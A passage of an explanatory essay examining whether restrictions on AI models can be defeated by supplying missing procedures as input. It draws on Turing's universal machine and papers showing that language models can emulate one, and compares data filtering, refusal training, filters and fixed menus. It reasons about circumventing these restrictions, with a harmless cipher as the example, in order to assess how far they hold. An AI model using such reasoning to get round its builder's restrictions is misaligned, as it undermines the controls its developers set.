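# Whether restrictions on a general-purpose AI model can be defeated by supplying the missing procedure as input

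## The universal machine and the ways a model can be restricted

A universal machine can carry out any computation when given a description of that computation as input. The British mathematician Alan Turing worked out the idea in 1936, and almost every modern computer is based on it. A laptop can play chess or add up invoices with the same circuits by running a different program for each task. A program is a piece of text that the machine reads and acts on.

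Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also read text and act on it. The companies that build or deploy them often want to limit what they do. A shop may want an assistant that discusses orders but not tax law, and a developer may want a public model that lacks information about certain dangerous subjects. A restricted model is a general-purpose model that its builder has tried to confine to certain functions or keep from performing others. But users control much of a model's input, and they can type in a supplied procedure, meaning instructions, rules, worked examples or facts that the model lacks. If a language model is a universal machine, then perhaps a user who can supply the procedure can restore any function that was removed.

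How much of that suspicion is right depends on what universality requires and on which of several different kinds of restriction the builder used.

### One machine that reads any table of rules

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) compared a person working out a number on paper to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions. Instead of paper, the machine has a tape divided into squares, and it scans one square at a time. Its next move depends only on its current condition and the symbol in that square. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition.

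A table of rules therefore describes such a machine completely. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, leaving a blank square after each figure, and it needs four rules:

| Condition | Symbol scanned | Action | Next condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

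This machine does one job. To get a different sequence, someone has to build a different machine.

Turing then encoded the table as a string of letters. He wrote condition number 1 as DA, condition number 2 as DAA, and so on; he wrote a blank as D, the figure 0 as DC and the figure 1 as DCC. The first rule in the table becomes DADDCRDAA: in condition 1 (DA), on a blank (D), print 0 (DC), move right (R), go to condition 2 (DAA). The four rules, separated by semicolons, form what he called the machine's standard description, which can be written on a tape. Replacing each character with a digit gives a whole number, which begins 3133253117.

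Turing next described one machine, the universal machine, that takes such a tape. If the tape starts with the standard description of any other machine, the universal machine prints the sequence that the other machine would have printed. It keeps a running record of the other machine's condition and tape, and at each step it finds the rule that applies and updates the record accordingly. Turing arrived at this design by imagining a machine with another machine's rules written inside it, and then treating those rules as "capable of being taken out and exchanged for others".

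People in the field did not find this obvious. In 1956, twenty years after Turing's paper, Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I computer, wrote that it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered" if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same logic as one for preparing a department store's bills (quoted in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare).

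A programming textbook published online by Source Academy has students build a small universal machine called an evaluator, a program that runs other programs. The evaluator contains no code for computing factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), but it can compute them when given a short definition of the factorial. The user writes that definition as a program, and the evaluator processes it as a string of characters according to fixed rules. Any system that reads rules as data and acts on them in this way is an interpreter. An inspector who found no factorial function in the evaluator's code would learn very little about what the evaluator will compute.

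The usual answer to how much a universal machine can do is the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached separately. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a method as effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, yields the result in a finite number of steps when followed without error, and can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, without any insight or ingenuity. Nobody can prove the thesis outright, because this notion of a method is informal. The main support for it is that Turing and Church started from very different definitions and ended with the same set of functions.

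Some functions are outside that set. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program could always decide this correctly. One could then write a second program that takes a program as input, uses the first to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it did not stop. So no program can solve the halting problem, and adding instructions to a universal machine will not help. Turing used a similar result to settle the Entscheidungsproblem of his title, the question of whether a mechanical method could decide which formulas of a logical system are provable.

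### A calculator with no multiplication

A simple calculator shows how this applies to restrictions. The calculator can add, compare two numbers and repeat an instruction, but its maker has left out multiplication. A user who wants 4 times 3 enters the instruction "add 4, three times". The calculator starts with a total of 0 and a count of 0, and compares the count with 3. While the count is less than 3, it adds 4 to the total and 1 to the count, then compares again. The total goes from 4 to 8 to 12. When the count reaches 3, the calculator stops, having multiplied 4 by 3 using only the operations its maker gave it.

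If the calculator loses the ability to repeat a step, it can still add 4, but it cannot carry out "three times". The user could write out "add 4, add 4, add 4" and get 12, but the user has then done the repeating. The written-out list is also less than multiplication, because its length is fixed, while the general rule "add *m*, *n* times" has to work for whatever *n* is chosen later.

The first calculator lacked a function, while the second lacks an operation that the function depends on. A supplied procedure makes up for a missing function only if the machine already has every operation the procedure uses.

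Neither calculator is a universal machine. *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)*, a blog post by vinidlidoo, lists three requirements for universality: memory that can grow without limit, behaviour that branches according to the data, and repetition without limit. A calculator with an eight-digit display already fails the memory requirement, yet it still multiplied 4 by 3. A machine can fall well short of universality and still regain a function that its maker left out, so showing that a model is not strictly universal does not guarantee that a restriction on it will hold.

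### How a language model takes in a procedure

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, written p(next token | all tokens so far). Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step. The process normally continues until the model produces a special stop token or the text reaches a maximum length (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*).

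That maximum is the context window, the most text that the model can take into account at one time. Turing's tape has no such limit. With ordinary decoding, once the text is longer than the window, the model can no longer use the beginning.

A language model resembles Turing's machine in that each new token joins the input for the next step, so the model can use its own output as working notes. If it writes "total 8, count 2", it can read those figures when it produces the next line. Lewandowski and colleagues compare this with a clerk who follows a book of instructions and keeps notes on paper. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text, serves as the book, and the growing text as the paper.

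In-context learning is doing a task from instructions or examples in the input, without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a user invents a language and types that the plural of "blip" is "blipka" and the plural of "dor" is "dorka", then asks for the plural of "fen". A capable model will answer "fenka". The rule appeared in no training text, and it is lost when the next user starts with a blank input. The input can also supply much more than a plural ending. Lewandowski and colleagues found a system prompt under which an unmodified public model from Meta correctly carried out each of 1,857 symbol-rewriting rules.

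They also use the term "programmability" for how easily someone can find an input that makes a machine compute what they want. Two machines may be able to compute exactly the same functions, even if one can be programmed with a plain English sentence and the other needs a string that takes months to find.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these pieces in place, the case against restricting a general-purpose model runs as follows.

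1. A universal machine can carry out any computation if someone gives it the program.
2. A language model that follows written instructions is a universal machine.
3. The forbidden function is a computation.
4. Someone can write a procedure for that function and submit it to the model.
5. Therefore someone can make the model perform the forbidden function.

The claim about universal machines (premise 1) is the most secure of the premises. It is a theorem for Turing machines, but extending it to "any computation" depends on the Church-Turing thesis, which would be false if someone found an effective method that no Turing machine could carry out. The theorem also assumes unlimited tape, unlimited time and error-free operation, none of which a real machine has.

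The step from following instructions to being universal (premise 2) is much easier to dispute. The calculator without repetition can follow "add 4", but it is not universal. A model could fall short because its context window is too small for the working, or because its errors accumulate over a long procedure. It can also be unclear how much of the computing the model itself does. The online essay *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* distinguishes a machine that imitates any other when given the right string from a system that people can use to simulate any computation by translating the problem into the system's terms and the result back out. If the translation can involve enough work, even a fixed, endless string of digits seems to pass the second, looser test, since the translator can search it for whatever answer is wanted. Similarly, if an engineer has to write software that splits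 a task into single steps, stores the results and gives the model one step at a time, then part of the universality belongs to the software. Lewandowski and colleagues claim to prove that a decoding process that can run over text of any length is universal. Their proof also relies on a translation, though a simple one for the trained model, in which a fixed code gives each symbol of the simulated system its own string of tokens.

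The premise that the forbidden function is a computation (premise 3) fails for something like the halting problem, but builders are unlikely to worry about users who want to solve that. More often, it fails because the forbidden thing is not a computation. A model can't post a parcel or read a thermometer just by following a typed procedure; it needs a connection to something outside itself. Knowledge is harder to classify. A telephone directory is not a calculation, but any finite list of facts is computable in the technical sense, because a machine can store the list and look entries up. The premise therefore holds for facts, but someone has to supply the list.

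That work falls under premise 4, where the argument seems weakest in practice. Someone has to know the procedure and also be able to write it down. Most people can recognise a friend's face, but hardly anyone could set out the rules by which they do it. The text has to fit in the context window along with the working, and the system has to accept it. Even when all these conditions are met, the argument does not show that restriction is pointless. A user who can write out every rule for decoding a cipher could decode it by hand, so the model saves that user labour, perhaps a great deal of it, without teaching them the method. The restriction is therefore still of some use to a builder who worried that the model would teach people the method.

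The conclusion also assumes, though the list omits it, that the model will act on what it receives. Turing's universal machine cannot decline a program, but a language model can be trained to, so the step from "could compute" to "someone can make it compute" needs a separate argument. Turing's paper contains the beginnings of one. He pointed out that adding irrelevant lines to a machine's table gives a different description of a machine that prints the same sequence, and he gave two different numbers for his 0, 1, 0, 1 machine as an example. Any function has infinitely many descriptions, so blocking one does not block the function. Whether a user can find a description that the model will act on depends on the particular model, and the theorem about universal machines does not settle it.

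### Four kinds of restriction

Different ways of restricting a model affect different premises. One harmless restriction is a ban on decoding messages in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet.

One way to restrict a model is to make sure it lacks the relevant knowledge. The builder can leave everything about ciphers out of the training text (data filtering), or alter the finished model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, what it learned about them (unlearning). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge as one use of data curation. The argument above applies most directly to this kind of restriction. The shift cipher's rule takes one line to write, and a model that can count through the alphabet can already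 perform every operation the rule needs.

Developers can instead leave the knowledge in the model and train it to refuse. After the main training, they reward some outputs and penalise others, which can teach the model to turn down requests about ciphers. A stricter version, called scoping, trains the model to answer only requests within a stated purpose and refuse the rest. A user who gives such a model the cipher's rule is giving it something it already has, and still has to get it to comply.

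A third approach leaves the model unchanged and puts separate filters around it, which check its inputs and outputs and block whatever they recognise as forbidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and other parts. A filter is part of the system, so anyone who has only the model, for example because the developer published its weights, doesn't have the filter. On a hosted service, the filter works against premise 4 because it can block a supplied procedure before it reaches the model, if it recognises the procedure. Developers often combine these measures. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a typical arrangement, in which a model is trained to refuse harmful prompts and filters also check its inputs and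 outputs.

The remaining possibility is a system that accepts only fixed operations. The customer picks "track my order" or "request a refund" from a menu and types an order number. No free text reaches an interpreter, so the customer has nowhere to enter the rule of the cipher. Premise 4 is therefore false of such a system. Designers of ordinary computers have tried the same approach. Applied to a language model, it removes most of what makes the model useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's general-purpose system. Such a chatbot is easy to mistake for a fixed-operation system because its purpose and screen may be narrow, but if customers can type what they like, their text still reaches the general-purpose interpreter.

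### Three meanings of "cannot"

When a sales document or a safety assessment states that a model "cannot" decode ciphers, the word "cannot" is vaguer than it looks. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) treats the problem philosophically. It appeared when capability testing was already growing into a research field, with government funding and attention from regulators. Judging restrictions requires distinguishing three senses of "cannot".

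A model is restricted in the strongest sense when no input could make it compute the function. For some functions, this is true of every machine. Tamburrini (1998) notes in *Turing machines* that, given Turing's thesis, proofs that no Turing machine can compute a function count as absolute limits on computing agents. For other functions, it is true only of a particular machine that lacks a needed operation, like the calculator that cannot repeat. A builder who says a general-purpose model is restricted in this sense is making a strong claim, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried.

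More often, "cannot" means that the model cannot do the task unaided. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, defines a model's capability on a task X as P(X = 1 | do(A = a)), the probability of success when the experimenter sets the task's prerequisites, A, to a chosen state *a*. This probability is the model's "natural" capability when nothing is supplied, its "intrinsic" capability when correct prerequisites are supplied, and its "resilience" when the supplied prerequisites are false. Suppose a model decodes 2 messages in 100 when simply asked and 95 in 100 when the input contains the cipher's rule. Saying that it "cannot decode ciphers" fairly describes its natural capability but is badly misleading about its intrinsic capability.

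*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses another definition, under which a careful test can miss what a model can do when given the procedure. It counts a capability as present only if average performance stays well above a baseline across a range of questions and prompts, and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting, or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs), can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training to acquire it. A model may average no better than the baseline on ordinary prompts, yet succeed every time with one long prompt that contains the whole procedure. If such a prompt works for a newly invented cipher, "latent" is an odd word for the result, since the method came from the prompt and was never in the model.

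Finally, "cannot" may mean only that the model has the knowledge and operations for the task but declines to do it, or that a filter blocks it. In all three cases, a tester who asks for a decoded message does not get one. Putting the rule into the input helps to tell the cases apart. If the model now decodes the message, it lacked only the rule. If it tries and gets the answer wrong, it may lack an operation or be following the steps unreliably. If it still declines, the tester has learned that it is unwilling but not whether it is able to decode the message.

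## Establishing whether a language model is a universal machine

The claim that a language model is a universal machine (premise 2 above) faces an immediate problem because a language model has a context window of fixed size, whereas Turing's machine can always move to a fresh square of tape. Four papers published between 2023 and 2026 get around this limit in different ways. Three test models that companies had already trained, and the fourth concerns a model that its authors designed on paper. To apply any of these results to a restricted model, one has to know what kind of claim it supports and what the researchers attached to the model to get it.

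### A fixed window is a finite memory

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of K tokens and a window of N tokens, and always picks the most probable next token. There are K^N ways to fill the window. A vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three gives eight. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096 gives a 1 followed by 20,480 zeros, which is still finite.

Under ordinary decoding, once the window is full, the oldest token drops out whenever a new one comes in, so the contents of one window determine the contents of the next. After at most K^N steps some window must recur, and from then on the model repeats the same stretch of text forever. A universal machine must be able to run programs that never repeat, such as one that counts upward forever. A model with a fixed window can't do this, because the numbers eventually become longer than the window. Dale Schuurmans (2023) states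 the limit formally in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, writing that a deterministic model that reads text of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape.

This objection is correct, but it should not reassure a builder much. The finite window rules out very long computations, but most of the functions a builder might want to remove are short, just as multiplying 4 by 3 was small enough for the calculator's eight-digit display. Decoding a hundred-letter message in a shift cipher, for example, takes perhaps a thousand tokens of working, which fits easily in a 4,096-token window.

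### Where memory that can grow comes from

A chatbot that discards the start of a long conversation does not have a growing memory. To get past this limit, a system needs a way to store text outside the context window and retrieve it later.

The most obvious way to give a model memory beyond its context window is an external store, where software saves parts of the model's output and returns them to its input when needed. A less familiar way is to slide the window over a text much longer than itself, reading from the front and appending the model's output to the end, so that every token eventually comes into view. An assistant that can write a file and open it again also has an external store. If the assistant has a tool that runs code, whether the model itself is universal hardly matters, because the code interpreter is already a universal machine (within the limits of its memory) and the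 model only has to pass it a program.

So the same model can be part of a universal system in one product and a finite one in another. Someone checking premise 2 for a particular product should look at how text leaves and re-enters the context window before testing the model.

### A trained model with an external store

Schuurmans took the external route with Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a trained Google model, without changing its weights. He wanted it to imitate a universal machine that Neary and Woods published in 2009. This machine has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1, which makes it one of the smallest universal machines known. Its table has 30 entries. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the scanned symbol unchanged and moves right, then goes to state B if the symbol was a 0 or stays in state A if it was a 1.

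The store holds the tape, the position of the scanned square, and one prompt for each state. In each cycle, the software fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the symbol from the scanned square and sends the result to the model. The prompt for state A gives one action for a 0 and another for a 1, and the model has to reply with the one that matches the symbol. The software then reads the reply, changes the stored tape and fetches the next prompt.

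Because one state ignores the symbol it scans, the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with random sampling switched off, and the model answered every one correctly. The test therefore covers a run of any length.

The model only narrowly succeeded. Schuurmans calls its behaviour "brittle" and reports that some other models failed. He could not get reliable answers to conditions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so he had to rewrite them all as plain "if, then" statements.

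Another question is whether the model or the software around it did the computing. Schuurmans limited the software to very simple operations, such as matching patterns and adding 1 to a number, so that universality would not come from the software alone. The following year, he and two co-authors wrote that the software had still weakened the result by doing some of the model's work. The model's remaining work was small enough that a table with 29 rows could replace it, but this is true of every universal machine. Neary and Woods's machine consists of a table with 30 entries and a tape, and its power comes from applying those few rules repeatedly to a memory that can grow.

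### Text as a queue

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the store and the pattern matching. Their method slides a short window over a growing text, and they noticed that this is almost exactly how a Lag system works. Hao Wang described Lag systems in 1963. A Lag system is a list of rules, one for each possible beginning of a text. At each step, the system finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the text and deletes the first symbol.

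It isn't obvious that such a system can imitate a tape, because it only ever reads from the front. The trick is to let the text go round in a loop. In the example below, a capital letter marks the square that the imitated machine is scanning, and the system looks at two symbols at a time under three rules:

- If neither letter is a capital, add the first letter unchanged.
- If the second letter is a capital, add the first letter as a capital.
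- If the first letter is a capital, add it in lower case.

| Text before the step | First two symbols | Added at the end | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b C d | a b | a | b C d a |
| b C d a | b C | B | C d a B |
| C d a B | C d | c | d a B c |

After three steps the capital has moved from c to b, one place to the left, and the letters are still in the same order around the loop.

Moving right is much harder. The form in which a letter goes back into the text depends on that letter and the one to its right, so the mark can only pass to the left. To move the mark one place right, the system has to send it left nearly all the way round the loop, using extra marks to record where it started and to recognise when it has arrived. With a text of 100 symbols, the imitated machine can move one square left in 200 steps, but a move to the right takes 980,400. Each step is a separate call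 to the language model. Schuurmans and colleagues wanted to prove that this kind of computation is possible, and did not intend it for practical use.

The system also needs a way to make the text longer. If every rule adds one symbol and deletes one, the length never changes, and the system can do only computations that fit in the space its input took up. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such a system is not universal, whatever its rules. It becomes universal once a few rules add two symbols, which they do when the imitated machine runs off the end of its tape and needs a new square. Chatbots already produce replies of varying length that end with a stop token, so replies of one or two symbols are within their normal operation.

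A Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols was built from Neary and Woods's machine. The full list of rules was put into a system prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a trained Google model, followed by two symbols. The model's answer was added to the end of the text, the two-symbol window moved along by one symbol, and the process repeated with the same system prompt. In a check of all 2,027 rules, the model applied every one correctly.

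Some software still has to run this loop, but it examines the symbols only to notice when to stop, so it is hard to argue that it does the computing. The authors admit that the arrangement is odd. Developers train a model to predict the token that comes right after its window, but here the software adds the predicted token to the end of a text that may be thousands of symbols longer. A programmer who can call the model from their own code could set this up in a few lines, but a customer typing into a chat box can't.

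### A transformer with a prompt for every function

Most earlier theory asked instead what a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, could do if someone chose its weights freely. The typical result was that for every computable function there is some transformer that computes it, though each function may need a different one. This has little bearing on restricted models, because a user can't choose the weights.

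*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves a result closer to the case of a user with a prompt. It constructs a single transformer of fixed size and shows that for every computable function, there is a prompt that makes the transformer compute that function on any input. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B. It is written in an alphabet of 23 tokens, which includes tokens for actions such as "move right on tape A", "write 1 on tape B" and "jump to another instruction if this square holds a 1". The transformer runs the program by writing down each action as it goes, and works out what is on the tapes from this record.

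They also ruled out trivial explanations. The transformer can't have memorised all the functions, because there are infinitely many of them and it has a finite number of weights. The prompt can't list the answers, because it is finite and there may be infinitely many inputs. Finally, the answers can't come from the code that translates the input into tokens and the output back again. That code is the same for every function, and it takes time proportional only to the length of the text, which is too little for most hard computations. This answers the earlier worry that a translator might be doing the computation.

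The transformer is also reasonably fast. If a two-tape Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer writes at most a constant multiple of t tokens. For machines with more tapes, the bound is a constant multiple of t log t, so a million-step computation would take at most about 20 million tokens, times a constant that depends on the function. This is much faster than the Lag system, although the two constructions are used to answer different questions.

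The proof makes some generous assumptions. The transformer can look back over its entire text, however long that becomes, so it isn't limited by a finite context window. Its arithmetic is exact, and its attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens) goes entirely to the best match instead of spreading over several. The number of binary digits of precision it needs grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the number of steps. More importantly, Qiu and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so their theorem shows that a transformer can be a universal interpreter but leaves open whether training has turned any particular model into one.

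Earlier research found that transformers that must answer at once, without writing intermediate steps, cannot determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A builder who stops a model from writing out its working would therefore leave it unable to solve some problems, including simple ones.

### From a 15-state machine to Llama 4

Lewandowski and colleagues, a group that again includes Schuurmans, returned to models that someone has actually trained. Their proof reduces a claim about every possible computation to a list of 1,857 checks:

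1. They start with the universal machine of Neary and Woods, which has 15 states and two symbols. If they can get a model to imitate this machine exactly, the model can run any program that the machine can run.
2. They turn the machine into a Lag system. Each symbol of the Lag system records three things: what is on a square of the tape, which state the machine is in if it is scanning that square, and any mark needed for moving around. This takes 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, somewhat fewer than in 2024. All but 14 of the rules add one symbol, and those 14 add two.
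3. They give each symbol its own pair of tokens, since a language model reads and writes tokens. This list of pairs is a codebook, and for the trained model they wrote it by hand.
4. They look for a system prompt that makes the model apply the rules. The prompt contains the whole list of rules. An automated search found the wording by trial and error, using the rules that the model had got wrong to improve the next attempt.
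5. They give the model each of the 1,857 pairs of symbols that have a rule and check that it replies with the right symbol or symbols and then stops. Llama 4, a model whose weights Meta has published, passed every check.

The rest of the argument is a short induction. The text is correct at the start. If it is correct at one step, the next two symbols match one of the 1,857 rules, the model gives the right answer, and the text is still correct at the next step. It therefore stays correct throughout the run.

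The argument works because the model receives only the system prompt and two symbols in each call, never the whole of the long text. It can therefore meet only a limited number of situations, and Lewandowski and colleagues tested them all. The argument also depends on switching off random sampling, so that a reply that is correct once will be correct every time. In normal use, a model may get some steps wrong, and those errors add up over a long run.

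They had previously done the same thing with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that version has since been deprecated, so outsiders can no longer check the result. This is partly why they moved to a model with public weights. They also say they will publish the system prompt and the code for the checks. Outside checks matter here because Schuurmans is an author of all three papers that test trained models, which makes their results less independent than those of three papers by separate groups would be.

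### How much the trained codebook does

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by guessing that almost any language model is already universal before training, when its weights are still random, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They called this guess extreme. Lewandowski and colleagues set out to test it.

A network with random weights can't follow a system prompt, so Lewandowski and colleagues instead trained a codebook consisting of two small networks. The encoder turns each symbol of the Lag system into a list of numbers for the random network to read, and the decoder turns the random network's output back into a symbol. Training adjusted the encoder and decoder, but not the random network's weights, until the random network produced the right output for all 1,857 rules. The researchers tried three types of network, with 30 different sets of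 random weights for each. Networks that were too small failed, but once the lists were 64 numbers long, every attempt succeeded, in some cases after only 1,000 rounds of training.

Some of the evidence suggests that the codebook, rather than the random network, has learned to compute. The random network contains no information about the rules and receives none as text, so the rules can only have come in through the codebook, which was trained on all 1,857 of them in every round. Training could also adjust far more numbers than there were rules, about 16,000 in total, because the codebook has 64 numbers for each of 250 symbols (the 249 plus a stop symbol).

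But the codebook can't apply a rule by itself, because it handles one symbol at a time and a rule's output usually depends on two. Only the random network combines the two. A fair comparison might be someone who receives a large grid filled in at random and chooses the labels for its rows and columns. With enough freedom, they can label it so that it works as the table they wanted. The resulting table is largely due to their choice of labels, even though they changed nothing in the grid.

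The codebook also passes the test that Qiu and colleagues applied to their own translation. It stays the same whatever program the universal machine is running, and it only looks up symbols, so the answers can't be hidden in it. But it does contain a good part of the interpreter. The most defensible reading is that the random network and the codebook are universal together, and that training made the codebook. An ordinary language model has a similar table as its first layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Developers train that table with the rest of the model, and a user who can only type text cannot replace it. Calling the combination "untrained" is therefore hard to justify, and the combination doesn't give anyone a way to use a random network through a chat box.

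| Result | Model | Memory that can grow | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans | Flan-U-PaLM 540B, trained | External store | 29 prompts, all correct |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained | Text read from the front | 2,027 rules, all correct |
| Qiu and colleagues | One transformer with weights chosen by hand | Unlimited window | Mathematical proof |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Llama 4, trained | Text read from the front | 1,857 rules, all correct |
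| Lewandowski and colleagues | Small networks with random weights | Text read from the front | 1,857 rules, all correct with a trained codebook |

### Does universality prove too much?

Universality is very common, even leaving aside the random networks. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model can carry out any computation if it can read from the front of a text and sometimes add two symbols to the end. A 4-gram model is a table of which symbols tend to follow which, based on runs of four symbols, and people used such tables long before large language models existed.

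If a 4-gram table is universal, then universality doesn't distinguish a model that could do harm from a useless one, which weakens the case for treating it as a warning. A laptop is also universal. It will run a program for the forbidden function if given one, and builders don't usually regard that as a failure of their restrictions.

The proofs also don't depend on what the model knows. Suppose someone writes a program for decoding a shift cipher, translates it into a starting text for the Lag system and runs it on Llama 4. The model spends hours looking up pairs of symbols in a list. It may know a great deal about ciphers and the alphabet, but it uses none of that knowledge, so the program has to contain everything needed to decode the message. The same program would have produced the decoded message instantly on a laptop, so a builder who fails to block this route gives the user no ability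 they didn't already have.

So I would not say that premise 2 is false, but it supports the argument much less than it first seemed to. A language model gives a builder reason to worry only if it offers something that a laptop doesn't.

### Programmability

Schuurmans and colleagues say that people can tell a language model what they want in ordinary language, without working out every step. A laptop needs a complete program, whereas a capable language model can fill in the gaps in a rough description from what it has learned. Lewandowski and colleagues centre their account on this ease of programming. In their view, a model already has the power to compute before training, and training makes it more programmable.

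The effort needed to program a network varies greatly. Programming a random network requires access to its internals and at least a thousand rounds of training. Making Llama 4 apply 1,857 arbitrary rules without a mistake requires an automated search for the right system prompt, but one typed sentence is enough to make it form plurals in an invented language.

Lewandowski and colleagues go further and argue that, because a universal system has a prompt for every computable behaviour, any failure to get a behaviour out of a model is in principle a failure to find the prompt. This holds for their arrangement, where the text can be any length, but not for a chatbot with a fixed context window. Only finitely many prompts fit in the window, and there are infinitely many computable functions, so most of them have no prompt.

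Even if a suitable prompt exists, it may be practically impossible to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that a long prompt with little structure is difficult to write by hand. Automated search methods also struggle with long prompts and often need examples of correct answers to guide them.

How much protection this gives depends on what the user knows. A user who doesn't know how a function works has to search for a procedure, and the size of that search protects the builder. But someone who already knows the procedure can write it down, and then all that matters is whether the model will follow it.

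A restriction that holds only because the current model is hard to program also gets weaker over time, and may not hold for the model's successor. In 2023, Schuurmans could not get Flan-U-PaLM to handle an "otherwise" reliably. A year later, he and his colleagues had a model that could apply any of 2,027 rules from one prompt. Developers want this improvement because a model that follows instructions better is a better product. Lewandowski and colleagues describe much of the training after a model's initial training as a way to spare users the work of writing prompts. They say that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, in effect look for better prompts themselves.

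### Restrictions that leave the interpreter in place

If a developer removes every text about ciphers from a model's training data, the model may know nothing about ciphers, but it doesn't need that knowledge to look up a pair of symbols in a list. Data filtering and unlearning remove facts and practised skills, but they don't target the ability to read a rule and apply it. Without that ability, a model could hardly follow instructions.

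Strictly speaking, someone who claims that the filtered model is universal still has to test it, because each of these experiments concerns one version of one model. Schuurmans and colleagues expected that other models would probably need their own system prompts and a fair amount of experimentation, and the same could be true of a model after unlearning. But I see little reason to expect the filtered model to fail, because none of the 1,857 rules relates to ciphers.

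A builder therefore can't support the claim "no input will make this model decode a cipher" by pointing to what they left out of the training data. Critics also can't conclude from the model's universality that anyone can restore the missing function. Whether the restriction is useful depends on how long the necessary text is, how much a person has to know to write it, and how often the model will make mistakes while following it, none of which can be determined from the theorems.

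## Working out what a supplied procedure costs to write and run

To restore a removed function, a user has to write the procedure, fit it and the intermediate work into the model's input, and have the model carry out the steps without a mistake that spoils the result. Anyone judging a restriction can estimate how demanding these requirements are with simple arithmetic, and the estimate is often more informative about a particular model than the theorems are.

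### What the model adds for someone who has the procedure

As with the cipher program for Llama 4, a user gains almost nothing by having a restricted model run a complete procedure, because an ordinary computer would do it better. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models written arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results. They produced the answer key with a script of about twenty lines that reads the same procedures and, for each step, looks up the two earlier results, applies the operation and stores the new result. On the 95-step procedures, the models' first answers were right 20% of the time on average.

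But people often have only a rough description. Suppose a user has read in a children's book that a secret message is decoded by moving each letter three places back. The book doesn't explain what to do with spaces, or with an A, which has nothing before it. A script that follows the description literally will fail at the first A. A capable language model will probably leave the spaces alone, continue from Z, and guess a smudged letter from the rest of the word. If the book has the direction wrong, the model may try the other way when the result is gibberish. The user gets the decoded message without having a procedure that a computer could run.

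Anyone judging a restriction should therefore usually assume a user who has an ordinary computer and an incomplete description of the procedure, such as a textbook page or some lecture notes. They should compare what this user can do with the restricted model to what the user can do with the computer alone. The exception is a claim that *no* input will work, because a single successful run with a complete procedure refutes it, even if the run is useless.

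### Gaps that reasoning can't fill

Whether a model can complete a partial description depends on what is missing. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution follows from these rules, so if a user supplies only the rules, a good enough reasoner could work out the rest.

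Facts are different, because a model can't infer arbitrary ones by reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models with a dictionary that gave each of a set of common five-letter words a random whole number from −99 to 99. The model had to look up words and keep a running total of their numbers. If a word were missing from the dictionary, the model couldn't infer its number. Similarly, a model that has seen a few plurals in an invented language can form new ones, but it can't work out that "blip" means "river".

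The user has to supply such facts, though the model may still save labour by finding the relevant lines in a thousand-page manual and combining them. To estimate the effort required, a judge can list the facts the task needs and ask where the user would get each one.

### Fitting in the procedure, the data and the working

The context window has to hold the procedure, the data it applies to and the working, and any of these can be the largest. If the input includes a telephone directory, the data takes up most of the space. The strategy for the Tower of Hanoi fits in a few sentences, but the working can be very long because the shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates about 10 tokens per move. At that rate, 12 disks take 40,950 tokens and 13 take 81,910, so a model that can write at most 64,000 tokens can write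 out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Twenty disks take about 10.5 million tokens.

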